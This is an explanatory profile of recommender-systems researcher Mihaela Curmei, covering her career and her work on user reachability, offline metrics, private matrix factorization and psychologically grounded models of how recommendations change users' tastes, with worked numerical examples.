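# Mihaela Curmei: career and research on how recommender systems and their users shape each other

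## Who is Mihaela Curmei, and what path has her career taken?

Mihaela Curmei is a machine learning researcher who studies how recommender systems and their users change each other. These systems predict what each user will like and choose which films, songs, posts or products to show. She studies how far a user can steer the recommendations, how the recommendations alter the user's tastes, and what happens when many users and several competing services all adjust to one another. She earned her PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024 and then became a research scientist at Meta.

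In her doctoral dissertation, *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, Curmei (2024) argues that machine learning algorithms are "not just predictive, but also interventional", since they change what they are trying to predict. Developers, by contrast, usually treat people's tastes as fixed facts that an algorithm has to guess. A news recommender could get high engagement by guessing well what a reader wants or by shifting the reader towards tastes that are easier to guess, and the engagement figure might be the same in both cases.

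### Princeton and Microsoft

Curmei earned an honorable mention at the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad and entered Princeton in 2013 to study operations research and financial engineering. In 2014 she won Moldova's national award for undergraduate student of the year. She graduated summa cum laude in 2017 and received the Procter & Gamble Prize for an outstanding senior thesis.

Amir Ali Ahmadi and Georgina Hall supervised that thesis, which is about fitting a polynomial to noisy data when the analyst already knows something about the shape of the curve. House prices, for instance, should rise with floor area, but ordinary least squares can easily return a curve that dips. The curve never dips if its derivative is at or above zero everywhere, but checking this for a polynomial in several variables is computationally hard in general. The sum-of-squares method instead requires the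 derivative to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stricter condition but one a computer can handle. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it can never be negative. Semidefinite programming, a well-understood kind of convex optimization, can search for such decompositions. Curmei and Hall took the idea further in *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2020), which covers convex curves and curves with bounds on their derivatives. In 2024, Curmei still counted the sum-of-squares work among the most technically sound research she had done.

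As a Microsoft intern in 2016, she worked on the index behind the Bing search engine. Most search engines use an inverted index, which stores a list of the documents containing each word. Bing had instead moved to giving each document a signature, a string of bits in which each word switches on a few positions. A search finds the documents that have all the bits for the query's words switched on. Signatures produce some false matches, and most people in the field had considered them worse than inverted indexes since the mid-1990s. In *BitFunnel*, Goodwin, Hopcroft and colleagues (2017) explain how Bing made signatures work, and that the main reason for using them was to save on operating costs. Curmei, one of the seven authors, had found inefficiencies in the matching algorithm and proposed a change that cut the computation needed for a search by 15%. SIGIR's *Awards* page lists the paper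 as the best of 2017 at SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval.

She went back to Microsoft after graduating and spent 2017 to 2019 in a group that built prototypes with outside partners. One project, Fizzyo, was a large British trial of physiotherapy for cystic fibrosis, in partnership with Great Ormond Street Hospital. The trial studied the effect of physical activity and whether games could help patients with their airway-clearance exercises. Curmei built the pipeline that turned readings from breath-pressure sensors and Fitbit trackers into usable data, and found clusters of activity that correlated with clinical outcomes.

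The other large project was the Famine Early Action Mechanism, a warning system that predicts famine risk six to twelve months ahead so that aid agencies can send money early. Working with the World Bank, she built the part that measures how much each risk factor contributes to a prediction. If a famine forecast works, the aid it triggers makes it wrong. A recommender poses a similar problem, though nothing suggests that her later research came from this project.

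### Berkeley and her collaborators

Michael Hopcroft, her manager at Microsoft and a co-author of the Bing paper, encouraged her to do a PhD. She started at Berkeley in 2019 under Ben Recht. In her dissertation's acknowledgements, Curmei credits Recht with teaching her to check that an idea makes sense in the simplest setting before adding complexity. The other members of her committee were Murat Arcak, Yixin Wang and Nika Haghtalab, whose work combines machine learning and economics. Arcak's class on population games got her interested in competition between services, and Wang shaped how she thinks about causal inference and social networks.

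Much of Curmei's research grew out of conversations with Sarah Dean, who introduced her to reachability. This concept from control theory describes which states a system can get to under a given set of allowed actions, and Curmei used it to measure how far users can steer a recommender. Andreas Haupt, another frequent collaborator, pressed her to spell out the normative implications of her work, meaning which outcomes would be good or bad for people and why. She and Haupt also wrote proofs and software and ran surveys together. She thanks AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates platforms' algorithms, for technical expertise and research vision. By then her research involved building web applications and browser extensions, which she had not expected.

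She also won an award for teaching Berkeley's course on data, inference and decisions. During the pandemic, she studied how Covid spread within households with Andrew Ilyas, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. In *Constructing and adjusting estimates for household transmission of SARS-CoV-2 from prior studies* (2021), they pooled 29 earlier studies and estimated that an infected person had a 24% chance of infecting a given household member. The estimate was 18% before they corrected for false negatives and cases without symptoms.

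The first part of her dissertation covers one user and one recommender. It starts with a single round of interaction (reachability), then turns to many rounds, using psychological models of how tastes change. The second part covers many users and many systems, with one chapter on algorithms that suggest links in social networks and another on services that compete for the same users.

### A recommender with one user and four films

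The first part uses a recommender model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a system describes each film with two numbers, called its item vector, which happen to match how much action and how much romance the film contains. The user's vector is (4, 2), which represents a strong taste for action and a weaker one for romance. To predict a rating, the system takes the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The spy romance below has the vector (0.6, 0.6), so its predicted rating is 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6.

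| Film | Item vector | Known rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car chase | (1, 0) | 4 | 4.0 |
| Wedding drama | (0, 1) | 2 | 2.0 |
| Spy romance | (0.6, 0.6) | none | 3.6 |
| Costume drama | (0.2, 0.9) | none | 2.6 |

The system learns these vectors from a huge table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film, in which most cells are empty. One common procedure starts from rough guesses. It adjusts the user vectors to match the known ratings as closely as possible while holding the item vectors fixed, then adjusts the item vectors while holding the user vectors fixed, and repeats. This is called matrix factorization because it approximates the table as the product of two much thinner ones. The numbers it finds need not correspond to recognizable categories such as action and romance.

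The system then turns scores into recommendations. A greedy rule always shows the top-scoring film. Softmax selection instead picks a film at random, with probability proportional to exp(beta × score). With beta at 1, the spy romance has a 73% chance of being recommended and the costume drama 27%. With beta at 3, the split is about 95 to 5, and at 0 the two films are equally likely. Some randomness is useful because the system otherwise never collects ratings for films it has wrongly scored too low.

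A developer can test the predictions by hiding some stored ratings during training and then comparing the two. Suppose the hidden ratings are this user's for the last two films, a 5 and a 2. The predictions miss by 1.4 and 0.6, so the root mean squared error (RMSE) is about 1.08, which is large on a five-point scale. But the predictions put the two films in the right order, so nDCG, a score that is higher when the best-liked items are nearer the top, would be a perfect 1. Both are offline metrics, which measure accuracy on stored data without showing anyone a new recommendation.

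Now suppose those two ratings don't exist yet and the system goes live. It shows the spy romance, the user gives it a 5, and the system refits the user vector to the three ratings it has. The new vector is roughly (4.5, 2.5), and the prediction for the costume drama rises from 2.6 to 3.1, although this user has never seen it and would give it a 2. The new score affects what the system shows next, and therefore what it learns next, which creates a feedback loop. The loop is mild so far because the user's tastes haven't changed. If watching the spy romance also makes the user like romance more, the ratings the system is trying to predict will change too.

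The item vectors stayed fixed in that last step, and Curmei also assumes they are fixed when analysing one user and one system. This seems reasonable because one more rating hardly moves the vector of a film that thousands of people have rated, but it can move the rater's own vector a lot.

### Do better offline scores give users better recommendations?

Most academics have no platform to experiment on, so they judge new recommenders almost entirely by offline metrics. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Krauth, Dean and five colleagues, including Curmei, tested this practice on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew because they had programmed them.

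The researchers ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, most of which had 1,000 users and 1,700 items. The recommenders ranged from a random guesser and a popularity ranking to matrix factorization and neural networks, plus an "oracle" with access to the true ratings. The researchers drew 100,000 ratings at random, tuned and trained each recommender on them, and computed its offline scores. In the main experiment, they then picked 200 users at each step, showed each one the unseen item with the highest predicted rating, collected the new ratings and retrained the recommender from scratch, repeating this until they had 200,000 ratings. They ran ten trials for each pairing of recommender and environment and measured success by the average rating of the recommended items.

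In all six environments the offline metrics predicted that average, so the habit has some basis. But beyond a certain point, further gains in nDCG came with only slightly higher ratings. A low RMSE was enough for picking good items, but it wasn't necessary. Two matrix factorization methods did no better than LLORMA, even though LLORMA's RMSE was clearly worse. In the four-film example, too, the predicted ratings are well off but the order is right.

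Given what Curmei went on to study, the most interesting result is how the crude popularity ranking performed. Its nDCG was about as bad as that of random guessing, and in a world with fixed tastes it also performed like random guessing. But in the main environment, tastes changed. Each time users saw a topic, they liked it a bit more and the other topics a bit less, with a boredom penalty for too much of one topic in a short time. There the popularity ranking did much better than random guessing. Showing everyone the same things had raised the average liking for two topics from around 3 to above 4.5. In effect, the recommendations became good because they changed users' tastes, which no offline score could have detected. The average rating doesn't show whether the simulated users were better off.

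Other recommenders' performance differed from their offline scores for different reasons. AutoRec, a neural model, barely beat random at the first step but caught up with the best once it could train on ratings from its own recommendations. CF-NADE, another neural model, did worse when users' tastes changed.

Krauth and colleagues also tried starting with only 1,000 ratings and adding randomness to the selection. More randomness always improved accuracy across the whole population of users and items, but it didn't always give users better recommendations. It lowered the average rating for one matrix factorization method but helped a Bayesian version. They ran each of these settings only once, so the contrast deserves less weight than the main results.

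A bigger reason for caution is that the starting ratings were a uniform random sample, while real data come from whatever people chose to watch and whatever the previous recommender showed them. The researchers did this on purpose, to isolate the effect of the feedback loop. But it removes one of the main reasons to distrust offline metrics in practice, so the results are probably somewhat too optimistic. The researchers think failure in a simulator should count as strong evidence against a system, but that success in one doesn't guarantee success on a real platform.

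Other researchers later provided evidence from a real platform. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a large experiment on the shopping site OTTO. A new offline metric, OD@20, predicted how often a click led to a purchase. The best proxy for units sold was OD@20 multiplied by Recall@20, the share of relevant items that appear in the top twenty. So offline metrics can predict real outcomes, but the right metric depends on the outcome. Neither of these outcomes measures how much people liked what they got.

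### Google, and a paper on privacy

Curmei spent the summer of 2022 as a student researcher at Google, where Walid Krichene and Li Zhang taught her about privacy. They worked on a problem that arises from matrix factorization. If a system learns item vectors from people's ratings and publishes them, an outsider may be able to infer what someone watched.

The standard protection is differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in the ratings of just one user. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the level of users if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs Y,

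Pr(A(D) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ Y) + δ.

This means that removing or replacing all of one person's ratings barely changes the odds of any result. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. To provide this privacy, the algorithm has to add noise during training, which does the most damage to films with few ratings.

Curmei, Krichene and colleagues (2023), in *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features*, recover some of the lost accuracy with facts that need no protection. They factorize two tables at once, the private ratings and a public table of item features, and make both share the same item vectors. The feature "director: James Cameron" then works like a fictitious user who has rated all of Cameron's films. At each round:

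- Each user computes their own vector on their own device, from their own ratings and the published item vectors.
- The server limits how much any one person can contribute, by capping ratings and the length of user vectors and by giving each rating from a heavy rater less weight.
- The server adds random noise to the sums it computes from private ratings, leaves the sums from public features exact, and solves for new item vectors from the two together.

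A setting called alpha controls how much the public part counts. A high alpha makes the item vectors steadier but ties them more closely to things like cast lists. Using the public features doesn't weaken privacy, because calculations on public data and already protected vectors can't leak any more private information.

The researchers ran the test on MovieLens 10M, a standard dataset with about 10 million ratings of 10,677 films by 69,878 users. They kept δ at 10⁻⁵ and varied ε from 1 to 20. Public information closed up to 60% of the accuracy gap between private and ordinary training, which was widest under the strictest privacy. Ratings from up to 70,152 other users, whose data the researchers treated as public, helped most overall. For less popular films, Wikidata information on genre, topic and cast helped most, and cast alone accounted for most of that gain. This is probably because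 people who rate films in public mostly rate famous ones, while Wikidata also covers obscure films.

One of the public sources Curmei and colleagues used, a set of similarity scores between films, may carry some information from the people the method is meant to protect. The scores came from an ordinary, non-private model trained on a larger MovieLens dataset. Curmei and colleagues mention removing overlapping users when they describe the public ratings, but not when they describe the similarity scores. The Wikidata result doesn't have this problem, and it's more practical, since few companies have 70,000 users willing to publish their ratings.

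The method also lets each user keep full control over their own vector, and so over their own recommendations, but strictly limits how much any one user can change the item vectors that everyone shares.

After finishing her PhD in 2024, Curmei joined Meta in Menlo Park, California, where she still worked as of January 2026. The only 2025 entry on her page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is the journal version of her polynomial regression paper with Hall, published in *Operations Research* eight years after the Princeton thesis.

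## How much can a user steer what a recommender shows?

Suppose someone has rated action films for years and now wants to see costume dramas. They can rate new films and change old ratings, but whether this works depends on both what they do and how the system responds. A researcher can analyse the system directly, but people's behaviour is hard to predict. Curmei's work on user agency, meaning a user's ability to influence their recommendations, therefore assumes almost nothing about behaviour. She asks what the user could achieve with the best possible choice of ratings.

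### From yes or no to a probability

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) call an item reachable if some allowed change to a user's ratings makes the system recommend it. They found a geometric test for systems that always show the top-scoring item. It uses the convex hull of the item vectors, which is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around all the vectors plotted as points. Only items at the hull's corners can score highest. Any other item is a blend of the corner items, so its score is an average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them.

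Dean and her co-authors then audited models trained on 10 million MovieLens ratings. When the models represented each film with 16 numbers, they could confirm that about 60% of the 10,681 films were reachable by someone who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or more numbers, the figure was about 99%. Their test can miss reachable films, so the true shares may be higher. Films that failed the test tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings, and a film that the system never shows is unlikely to gain many more.

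A yes-or-no answer is less useful when the system picks items partly at random, since every item then has some chance. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replaced it with a probability. Their maximum reachability for user u and item i is

ρ*(u, i) = max over a ∈ A of Pr(the system recommends i to u after action a),

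where A is the set of actions open to the user, such as giving ten particular films any rating from 1 to 5.

The user in the four-film example gave the car chase a 4 and the wedding drama a 2. With beta at 1, the spy romance had a 73% chance of being recommended and the costume drama 27%. If the user can change both ratings, they maximize the costume drama's chance by giving the car chase a 1 and the wedding drama a 5. The user vector becomes (1, 5), the costume drama scores 4.7 against 3.6 for the spy romance, and its chance rises to 75%, so its ρ* is 0.75. The spy romance's ρ* is 0.85, which the user reaches by giving the opposite ratings. The two values add up to more than 1 because they require different ratings.

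Curmei and her co-authors build three other measures on this one. Lift is ρ* divided by the item's probability when the user isn't trying to steer. For the costume drama, lift is about 2.8. Discovery is the share of candidate items whose probability a user can push above some threshold, usually the probability each would have in a uniformly random draw. Availability is an item's probability averaged over users, and the best case assumes every user is trying to get that item.

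Lift is the closest of these to agency, because randomness can give people access to items without giving them any control. If the system picks uniformly at random, every item has a chance, but the user can't change that chance, so every lift is 1. With beta at 3, the user can raise the costume drama's chance from 5% to 96%, a lift of about 20.

### How to find the best ratings

The answer is easy to see when a user has two ratings to adjust, but not when there are twenty ratings and thousands of competing films. An audit also has to solve the problem again for every pair of user and item. For many common recommenders, the problem is convex, which makes it easier to solve.

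One reason is the way scores respond to ratings. In matrix factorization with fixed item vectors, a simple update to the user vector p is

p⁺ = p + α Σ (r_k − q_k·p) q_k,

where the sum runs over the films the user is rating, q_k is a film's item vector, r_k is its rating and α is a step size. Each new score is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the ratings, which makes it an affine function of them. The same is true of nearest-neighbour models, which predict a rating by averaging the user's ratings of similar items.

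The other reason is softmax selection. If s_j is the score of item j, then

−log Pr(i) = log Σ_j exp(β s_j) − β s_i.

The first term on the right is convex in the scores and the second is linear. Since the scores are affine in the ratings, the whole expression is also convex in the ratings. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, which a standard solver can find. If the minimum value is γ, then ρ* = e^(−γ). On a desktop computer, this took Curmei and colleagues under a second per pair for matrix factorization on MovieLens and about ten seconds for nearest neighbours.

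### Does steering have to cost accuracy?

Curmei and her co-authors prove that a recommender can let users reach every item without predicting less accurately. Their proof uses a construction that is easy to check on a small case.

Suppose a model describes three films with one number each: 1, 2 and 3. A user with the number p gives them scores of p, 2p and 3p. If p is positive the third film wins, if p is negative the first one does, and if p is zero they tie. The middle film can never be the sole top choice. Its softmax probability is

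1 / (e^(−βp) + 1 + e^(βp)),

which never exceeds 1/3, whatever beta is.

Adding a second number to each film can give every item vector a length of 3, making the vectors (1, √8), (2, √5) and (3, 0). If every existing user gets a second number of 0, the predicted ratings don't change, so the model is exactly as accurate as before. But the films now lie on a circle, so each one is a corner of their convex hull. A user vector of (2, √5) gives them scores of about 8.3, 9 and 6, so the middle film comes first. Its probability is about 0.64 with beta at 1 and 0.88 with beta at 3.

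The general proof likewise adds one number to the d numbers that describe each item. If C is the length of the longest item vector, the number added to an item vector q is √(C² − ‖q‖²), which puts every item on a sphere of radius C. As beta grows, ρ* then approaches 1 for every target item.

This only works if users can move their vectors in every direction, including the new one. To do that, they need at least d + 1 items to rate whose extended vectors are linearly independent. In her dissertation, Curmei adds that any d + 1 distinct items will do, which isn't quite right. Suppose a model has one number for action and one for romance, and the user can rate only three different films, all with action and no romance. No ratings of these films will change the romance number in the user's vector.

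The proof also allows any real number as a rating. The vector (2, √5) predicts a rating of 9 for the middle film, which is too high for a five-star scale. Halving the vector brings all three predictions below 5 and keeps their order, but the middle film's probability falls to 0.52 when beta is 1.

A bigger reservation is that the accuracy guarantee covers only the predictions made before anyone steers. Once a user's second number moves away from 0, it affects all of that user's predictions, and the films' second numbers came from a formula rather than from data about taste. So the theorem shows that accuracy on stored ratings doesn't rule out reachability, but not that the system would still predict well after users had steered it.

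### The audit of films, music and news

Curmei and her co-authors audited recommenders trained on three datasets. MovieLens 1M has about a million star ratings of 3,706 films from 6,040 users. They also took 13,698 users and 20,109 musical artists from LastFM, and 50,000 users and 247 news subcategories from MIND, a Microsoft News dataset. The music and news data contain no star ratings, so in place of ratings they used the logarithm of one plus the number of listens or clicks.

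They compared three kinds of user action. In "history edits", users change their ratings of K random items they have already rated. In "future edits", they rate K random items they haven't seen. In "next K", they rate the K unseen items with the highest predicted scores. This is the closest of the three to what most commercial systems offer. K was 5, 10 or 20. For each MovieLens setting, the researchers computed ρ* for 176 users and 500 random films per user.

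More random selection gave a higher ρ* on average, while less random selection gave a few items a very good chance and produced higher lifts. At very large betas, the lifts were high mostly because the starting probabilities were tiny. Letting users rate more items always helped, especially when there was little randomness.

The table shows the main result, the rank correlation between an item's popularity (defined here as its average rating) and its availability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Users could rate the next ten items, and beta was 2.

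| Data and model | Correlation at baseline | Correlation in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, matrix factorization | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MovieLens, nearest neighbours | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MIND, matrix factorization | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| LastFM, matrix factorization | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The paper's appendix and Curmei's dissertation give 0.83 and 0.50 for the first row, which doesn't change the overall result. With matrix factorization, users could in principle get the recommender to show them many of the less popular films, so some of the bias in a live system would be due to their behaviour. With nearest neighbours, even a perfect strategy hardly helped. A rating in that model affects only similar films, and the next ten films tend to be similar to one another, so rating them has little effect on less similar ones.

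Curmei and her co-authors go too far in concluding that the nearest-neighbour model will spread popularity bias whatever users do. Their appendix shows that the best-case correlation almost vanishes when users can re-rate random films from their history. The bias comes from the model and the interface together, and the interface is probably easier to fix. The researchers suggest a sidebar that encourages people to re-rate old items.

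How much of this is bias is also debatable, since a system that predicts ratings should presumably recommend well-rated films more often. When the researchers measured popularity by the number of ratings instead, they saw no clear bias. They found no trend by the gender of users or artists either, and only weak links between how much people had rated and how much they could discover.

The audit doesn't test the theorem about accuracy. The matrix factorization models used 64 numbers per item, so the theorem would apply only if users rated at least 65 items, but the audit let them rate at most 20.

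### Agency or manipulation?

Other research treats the same sensitivity as a defect. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game between a "Jury" that designs a classifier and a "Contestant" who changes their own data to get a better result. A loan applicant might open extra accounts to look more creditworthy without becoming any more likely to repay. Such gaming makes the classifier less accurate, so Hardt and his co-authors look for classifiers that are robust to it.

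In Curmei's work, a strategic user's ratings change the model itself when it updates, whereas in strategic classification people alter the features they feed into a classifier that is already fixed.

She also judges the result differently, because a recommender has a different purpose. A lender wants to know something the applicant may prefer to hide, whereas a recommender is supposed to serve the person steering it. If that person wants costume dramas, there is no obvious reason to protect the system's earlier guess, and making the recommender robust to their ratings would take away their control. Robustness has drawbacks for people in strategic classification too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) deals with how more cautious rules can set a higher bar for honest people who deserve a good outcome.

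Her argument is convincing when users affect only their own recommendations, which her model guarantees by keeping item vectors fixed. On a real platform, a seller could use fake accounts to change what everyone else sees. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore also measure stability, or how little one user's recommendations change when another user edits their ratings. In their MovieLens tests, matrix factorization gave users more reachability but less stability than a recurrent neural network. A platform that wants to support agency has to consider how much users can change each other's recommendations as well as their own.

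### More rounds and more complex models

Curmei's measure covers one round, in which the user acts, the system updates, and then it makes recommendations. Sharma and colleagues extend it to several rounds, in which the user can rate only what the system has just shown, and each rating affects what comes next. Users could reach more over five rounds than over one, so a low one-round ρ* may understate what a patient user could reach.

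The neural network result suggests the opposite. Curmei's method works only when scores are affine in the ratings, which rules out many modern recommenders. If more complex systems respond less to one person's ratings, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, audits of simple models may overstate users' influence.

ρ* is an upper bound that users may not reach in practice, because they would need to know every item vector and solve the optimization problem themselves. A low ρ* is therefore strong evidence of a barrier, at least within that round and that set of actions, but a high ρ* shows only that an effective action exists.

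Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, tested how well simulated users, run by language models, could find target items by interacting with recommenders whose inner workings they couldn't see. After 200 rounds, their best method had levelled off at about 55% of the targets. In a 20-round test on MovieLens, it found only 6.8% of the film noir titles. These figures combine what a group of simulated users found, so one person would probably find less. The plateau is a limit on what these agents found, and a cleverer strategy might have found more, although Zhou and colleagues call the plateau a strict upper bound.

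### What does steering cost the user?

In the four-film example, the user got the costume drama by giving a film they liked a 1 and a film they disliked a 5. The ρ* of 0.75 includes no penalty for these false ratings, although they distort the system's data on the user's tastes and will probably lead to worse recommendations later. In 2019, Dean and her co-authors had also measured the difficulty of recourse, which they defined as the smallest change in ratings needed to reach an item, averaged over the reachable items. The 2021 measure leaves this out, so an item that takes one honest rating to reach can score the same as one that takes twenty false ones.

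In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies a burden that falls even on people who never lie. In his model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. The system tries to maximize time spent. Suppose some items are tempting and hold users longer, while others are rewarding and some users value them more. If a user keeps opening the tempting items, the system learns to keep showing them.

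Refusing a tempting item sends a clear signal, but the user loses whatever enjoyment it would have given. Let r(a) be the reward from a tempting item, r(b) the larger reward from a better one, and γ the weight the user gives to the next interaction relative to the current one. In the simplest hard case, always accepting the tempting items is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting the better items from then on is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must exceed

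r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

If the rewards are 8 and 10, the user has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If they are 9 and 10, the user has to look more than 10 ahead. Less patient users give in and get what the system tends to show, even though they could have steered it. This threshold applies when other users' behaviour pushes the system strongly towards tempting items. Steering can be easier if enough people share the user's interests.

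A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the required horizon. Suppose the rewards are 8 and 10, tempting items hold people twice as long, and the click reduces the user's payoff by 1. Under Shirali's formula, the horizon then falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The user no longer has to refuse tempting items completely, because the click provides part of the signal. This theoretical model shows how users can be able to steer a recommender but not find it worthwhile. It assumes that users know their own rewards and that the system knows every type of user's strategy, so the numbers aren't estimates for any real platform.

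Platforms can also make steering easier by giving users better controls. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) note that people rarely use existing controls such as "see less often" buttons, which often don't work. Their system lets users type what they want in plain language instead of working out which ratings would get it, and adds a term to each item's score for how well the item fits the request. They adapted the reachability idea to test how closely such requests could make one MovieLens user's recommendations resemble another's. In a separate small study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with this system than with traditional controls, and their engagement didn't fall.

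## How do recommendations change what people like?

Curmei could measure reachability while assuming almost nothing about how people behave, but to predict how recommendations affect a person's tastes, she needed a rule for how tastes change. Other researchers had already proposed several such rules, called dynamic preference models, and some predicted polarization and extremism.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that models of how preferences change should be based on psychology, and they propose four steps for building one. A researcher first names a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it, then writes it as an equation inside a model of a recommender. Next, the researcher uses theory or simulations to work out what the equation predicts. Finally, the researcher tests those predictions on data from a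 real platform and revises the equation if they fail.

The researchers took the first three steps for three effects, but not the fourth. They don't claim their equations would fit real data, and in her dissertation two years later, Curmei still left that work for the future.

All three equations start from the model behind the four-film example, with p for the user's taste vector, v for an item's fixed vector and random noise in the ratings, but now p changes after each recommendation. The system can't observe p, so it keeps an estimate and updates it from the ratings.

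### Mere exposure

People tend to like things more as those things become familiar. In a classroom experiment at Oregon State University in the 1960s, one person attended a course while covered in a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. An experiment with made-up products, such as a smoke filter, is closer to what a recommender does. Each extra showing of a product's shape raised its attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

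Curmei and colleagues model this by moving tastes a fixed fraction γ of the way towards whatever the system shows:

p⁺ = p + γ(v − p).

Suppose a user's tastes are (1, 0), so they like action and have no feelings about romance, and the system shows them a pure romance film, (0, 1). With γ at 0.1, their tastes become (0.9, 0.1). Each time the system shows the film again, the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth. After ten showings in total, about 35% of the original gap is left, and their tastes are roughly (0.35, 0.65).

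Their rating of the romance has risen from 0 to 0.65, but their rating of a pure action film has fallen from 1 to 0.35. The smoke-filter experiment supports the first change. The equation also assumes that liking one thing more makes people like other things less, which the experiment doesn't show.

The equation can also get the first change wrong. The user in the four-film example had tastes of (4, 2) and rated the car chase, whose vector is (1, 0), a 4. Seeing the car chase once would move the user's tastes to (3.7, 1.8), so the user would like it less. Seeing an item raises its rating only if that rating is below the squared length of the item's vector, which is 1 here. The simulations avoid the most severe cases by drawing tastes and items from the same distribution.

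In those simulations, the effect of mere exposure depended on how the recommender chose items:

- Under uniformly random recommendations, tastes drifted around the average item, leaving users lukewarm about most things.
- When the system always showed one item, or always showed the top-scoring one, tastes settled on a single item.
- Under softmax selection, tastes kept travelling. They moved faster when beta was low, and a high beta produced stronger tastes and higher engagement.

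The researchers repeated the simulations with a system that had access to users' true tastes and found the same patterns, so these come mainly from the changes in taste rather than from the system's mistakes about what users like.

### Operant conditioning

Animals and people repeat behaviour that brings rewards. In B. F. Skinner's experiment, a hungry rat that got food by pressing a button pressed it more and more often. Curmei and colleagues take this to mean that users of a recommender go back to content that was better than they expected and avoid content that was worse.

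Let r be the user's latest rating and r̄ a weighted average of their earlier ones, with more weight on recent ratings. The surprise is s = arctan(r − r̄), and tastes change by

p⁺ = p + γ|s|(sgn(s)·v − p).

Here sgn(s) is 1 after a pleasant surprise, which moves tastes towards the item, and −1 after a disappointment, which moves them towards its opposite. A bigger surprise of either kind moves them further. Both the paper's preprint and Curmei's dissertation print the difference as r̄ − r, which would make people like whatever disappointed them. This contradicts the explanation beside it and the behaviour in the simulations, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

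The simulated users went through cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. Suppose the system always shows the top-scoring film. The first showing is a pleasant surprise, so the user likes the film more and rates it higher the next time, which is another pleasant surprise. Eventually the user's expectations catch up, and a bit of random noise makes one showing disappointing.

Disappointments lower a user's interest much more than pleasant surprises raise it. If a user with tastes of (1, 0) sees a film at (1, 0), a pleasant surprise can't move them any closer to it, but a disappointment of the same size pulls them towards (−1, 0), which is two units away. The system keeps showing the film, and the user's expectations fall more slowly than their ratings, so they keep being disappointed until they have almost no interest in anything. Once their expectations are low enough, something new can surprise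 them and the cycle restarts.

Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature. Psychologists may never have studied a stimulus that behaves like a recommender, or the equation may be wrong. The researchers suggest ways to fix the equation, such as weakening the response to disappointment.

Operant conditioning is also the least well supported of the three effects, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Most of the evidence comes from animals. The closest human example they give is an experiment in which shipping costs, delivery times and prices influenced which of two online shops people chose. People who pick the shop with cheaper delivery haven't necessarily changed their tastes. The researchers extended the theory to preferences themselves, since behaviourists like Skinner described only behaviour.

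### Hedonic adaptation

Third, changes in happiness tend to fade. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later, on a 100-point scale. Listeners enjoyed a song 15 points less after a minute than after ten seconds. Happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings.

The equation gives each person a fixed baseline b and pulls their tastes back towards it, whatever the system shows:

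p⁺ = p + γ(b − p).

The equation fits the evidence on boredom poorly. In the studies, people grew tired of a particular sticker, song or painting. In the equation, someone whose baseline includes a love of a painting never tires of it, and someone who has drifted from their baseline returns at the same speed whether or not they see the painting. A model of boredom would need to include what the person had just seen.

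Hedonic adaptation's pull is also weak at the strength used in the simulations, where γ was 0.01. If the user who started at (1, 0) also has that point as their baseline, and the system shows them only the pure romance indefinitely, with mere exposure at 0.1, the two effects balance at about (0.09, 0.91). The user then likes action only a tenth as much as romance. In the simulations, too, hedonic adaptation biased the movements caused by the other two effects but didn't stop them.

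The three equations give different predictions that a platform could check. Under mere exposure with softmax selection, ratings stay fairly steady while the content changes. Under operant conditioning, ratings swing up and down. Hedonic adaptation keeps people closer to one part of the catalogue.

### A recommender that keeps users moving

Two common measures of a recommender are engagement, here the average rating, and diversity. Curmei and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, which is highest when a user consumes every item equally often. If tastes are fixed, no other rule can achieve a higher entropy than softmax selection with the same average rating.

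The researchers then built a "persistent" recommender that beats softmax on both measures when mere exposure changes tastes. It uses the softmax probabilities but rules out any item that doesn't lie in the direction in which the user's tastes have just moved. If u is the system's latest estimate of the user's tastes and u′ the one before, it can show an item only if

v · (u − u′) > 0.

Suppose the estimate has just moved from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), a change of (−0.1, 0.1). Only films with more romance than action now pass the test. Of the four films, this excludes the car chase and the spy romance, the two the user likes most, and leaves the wedding drama and the costume drama. A larger catalogue usually contains something that the user already likes and that also shifts their taste a little further in the same direction, after which the system repeats the process.

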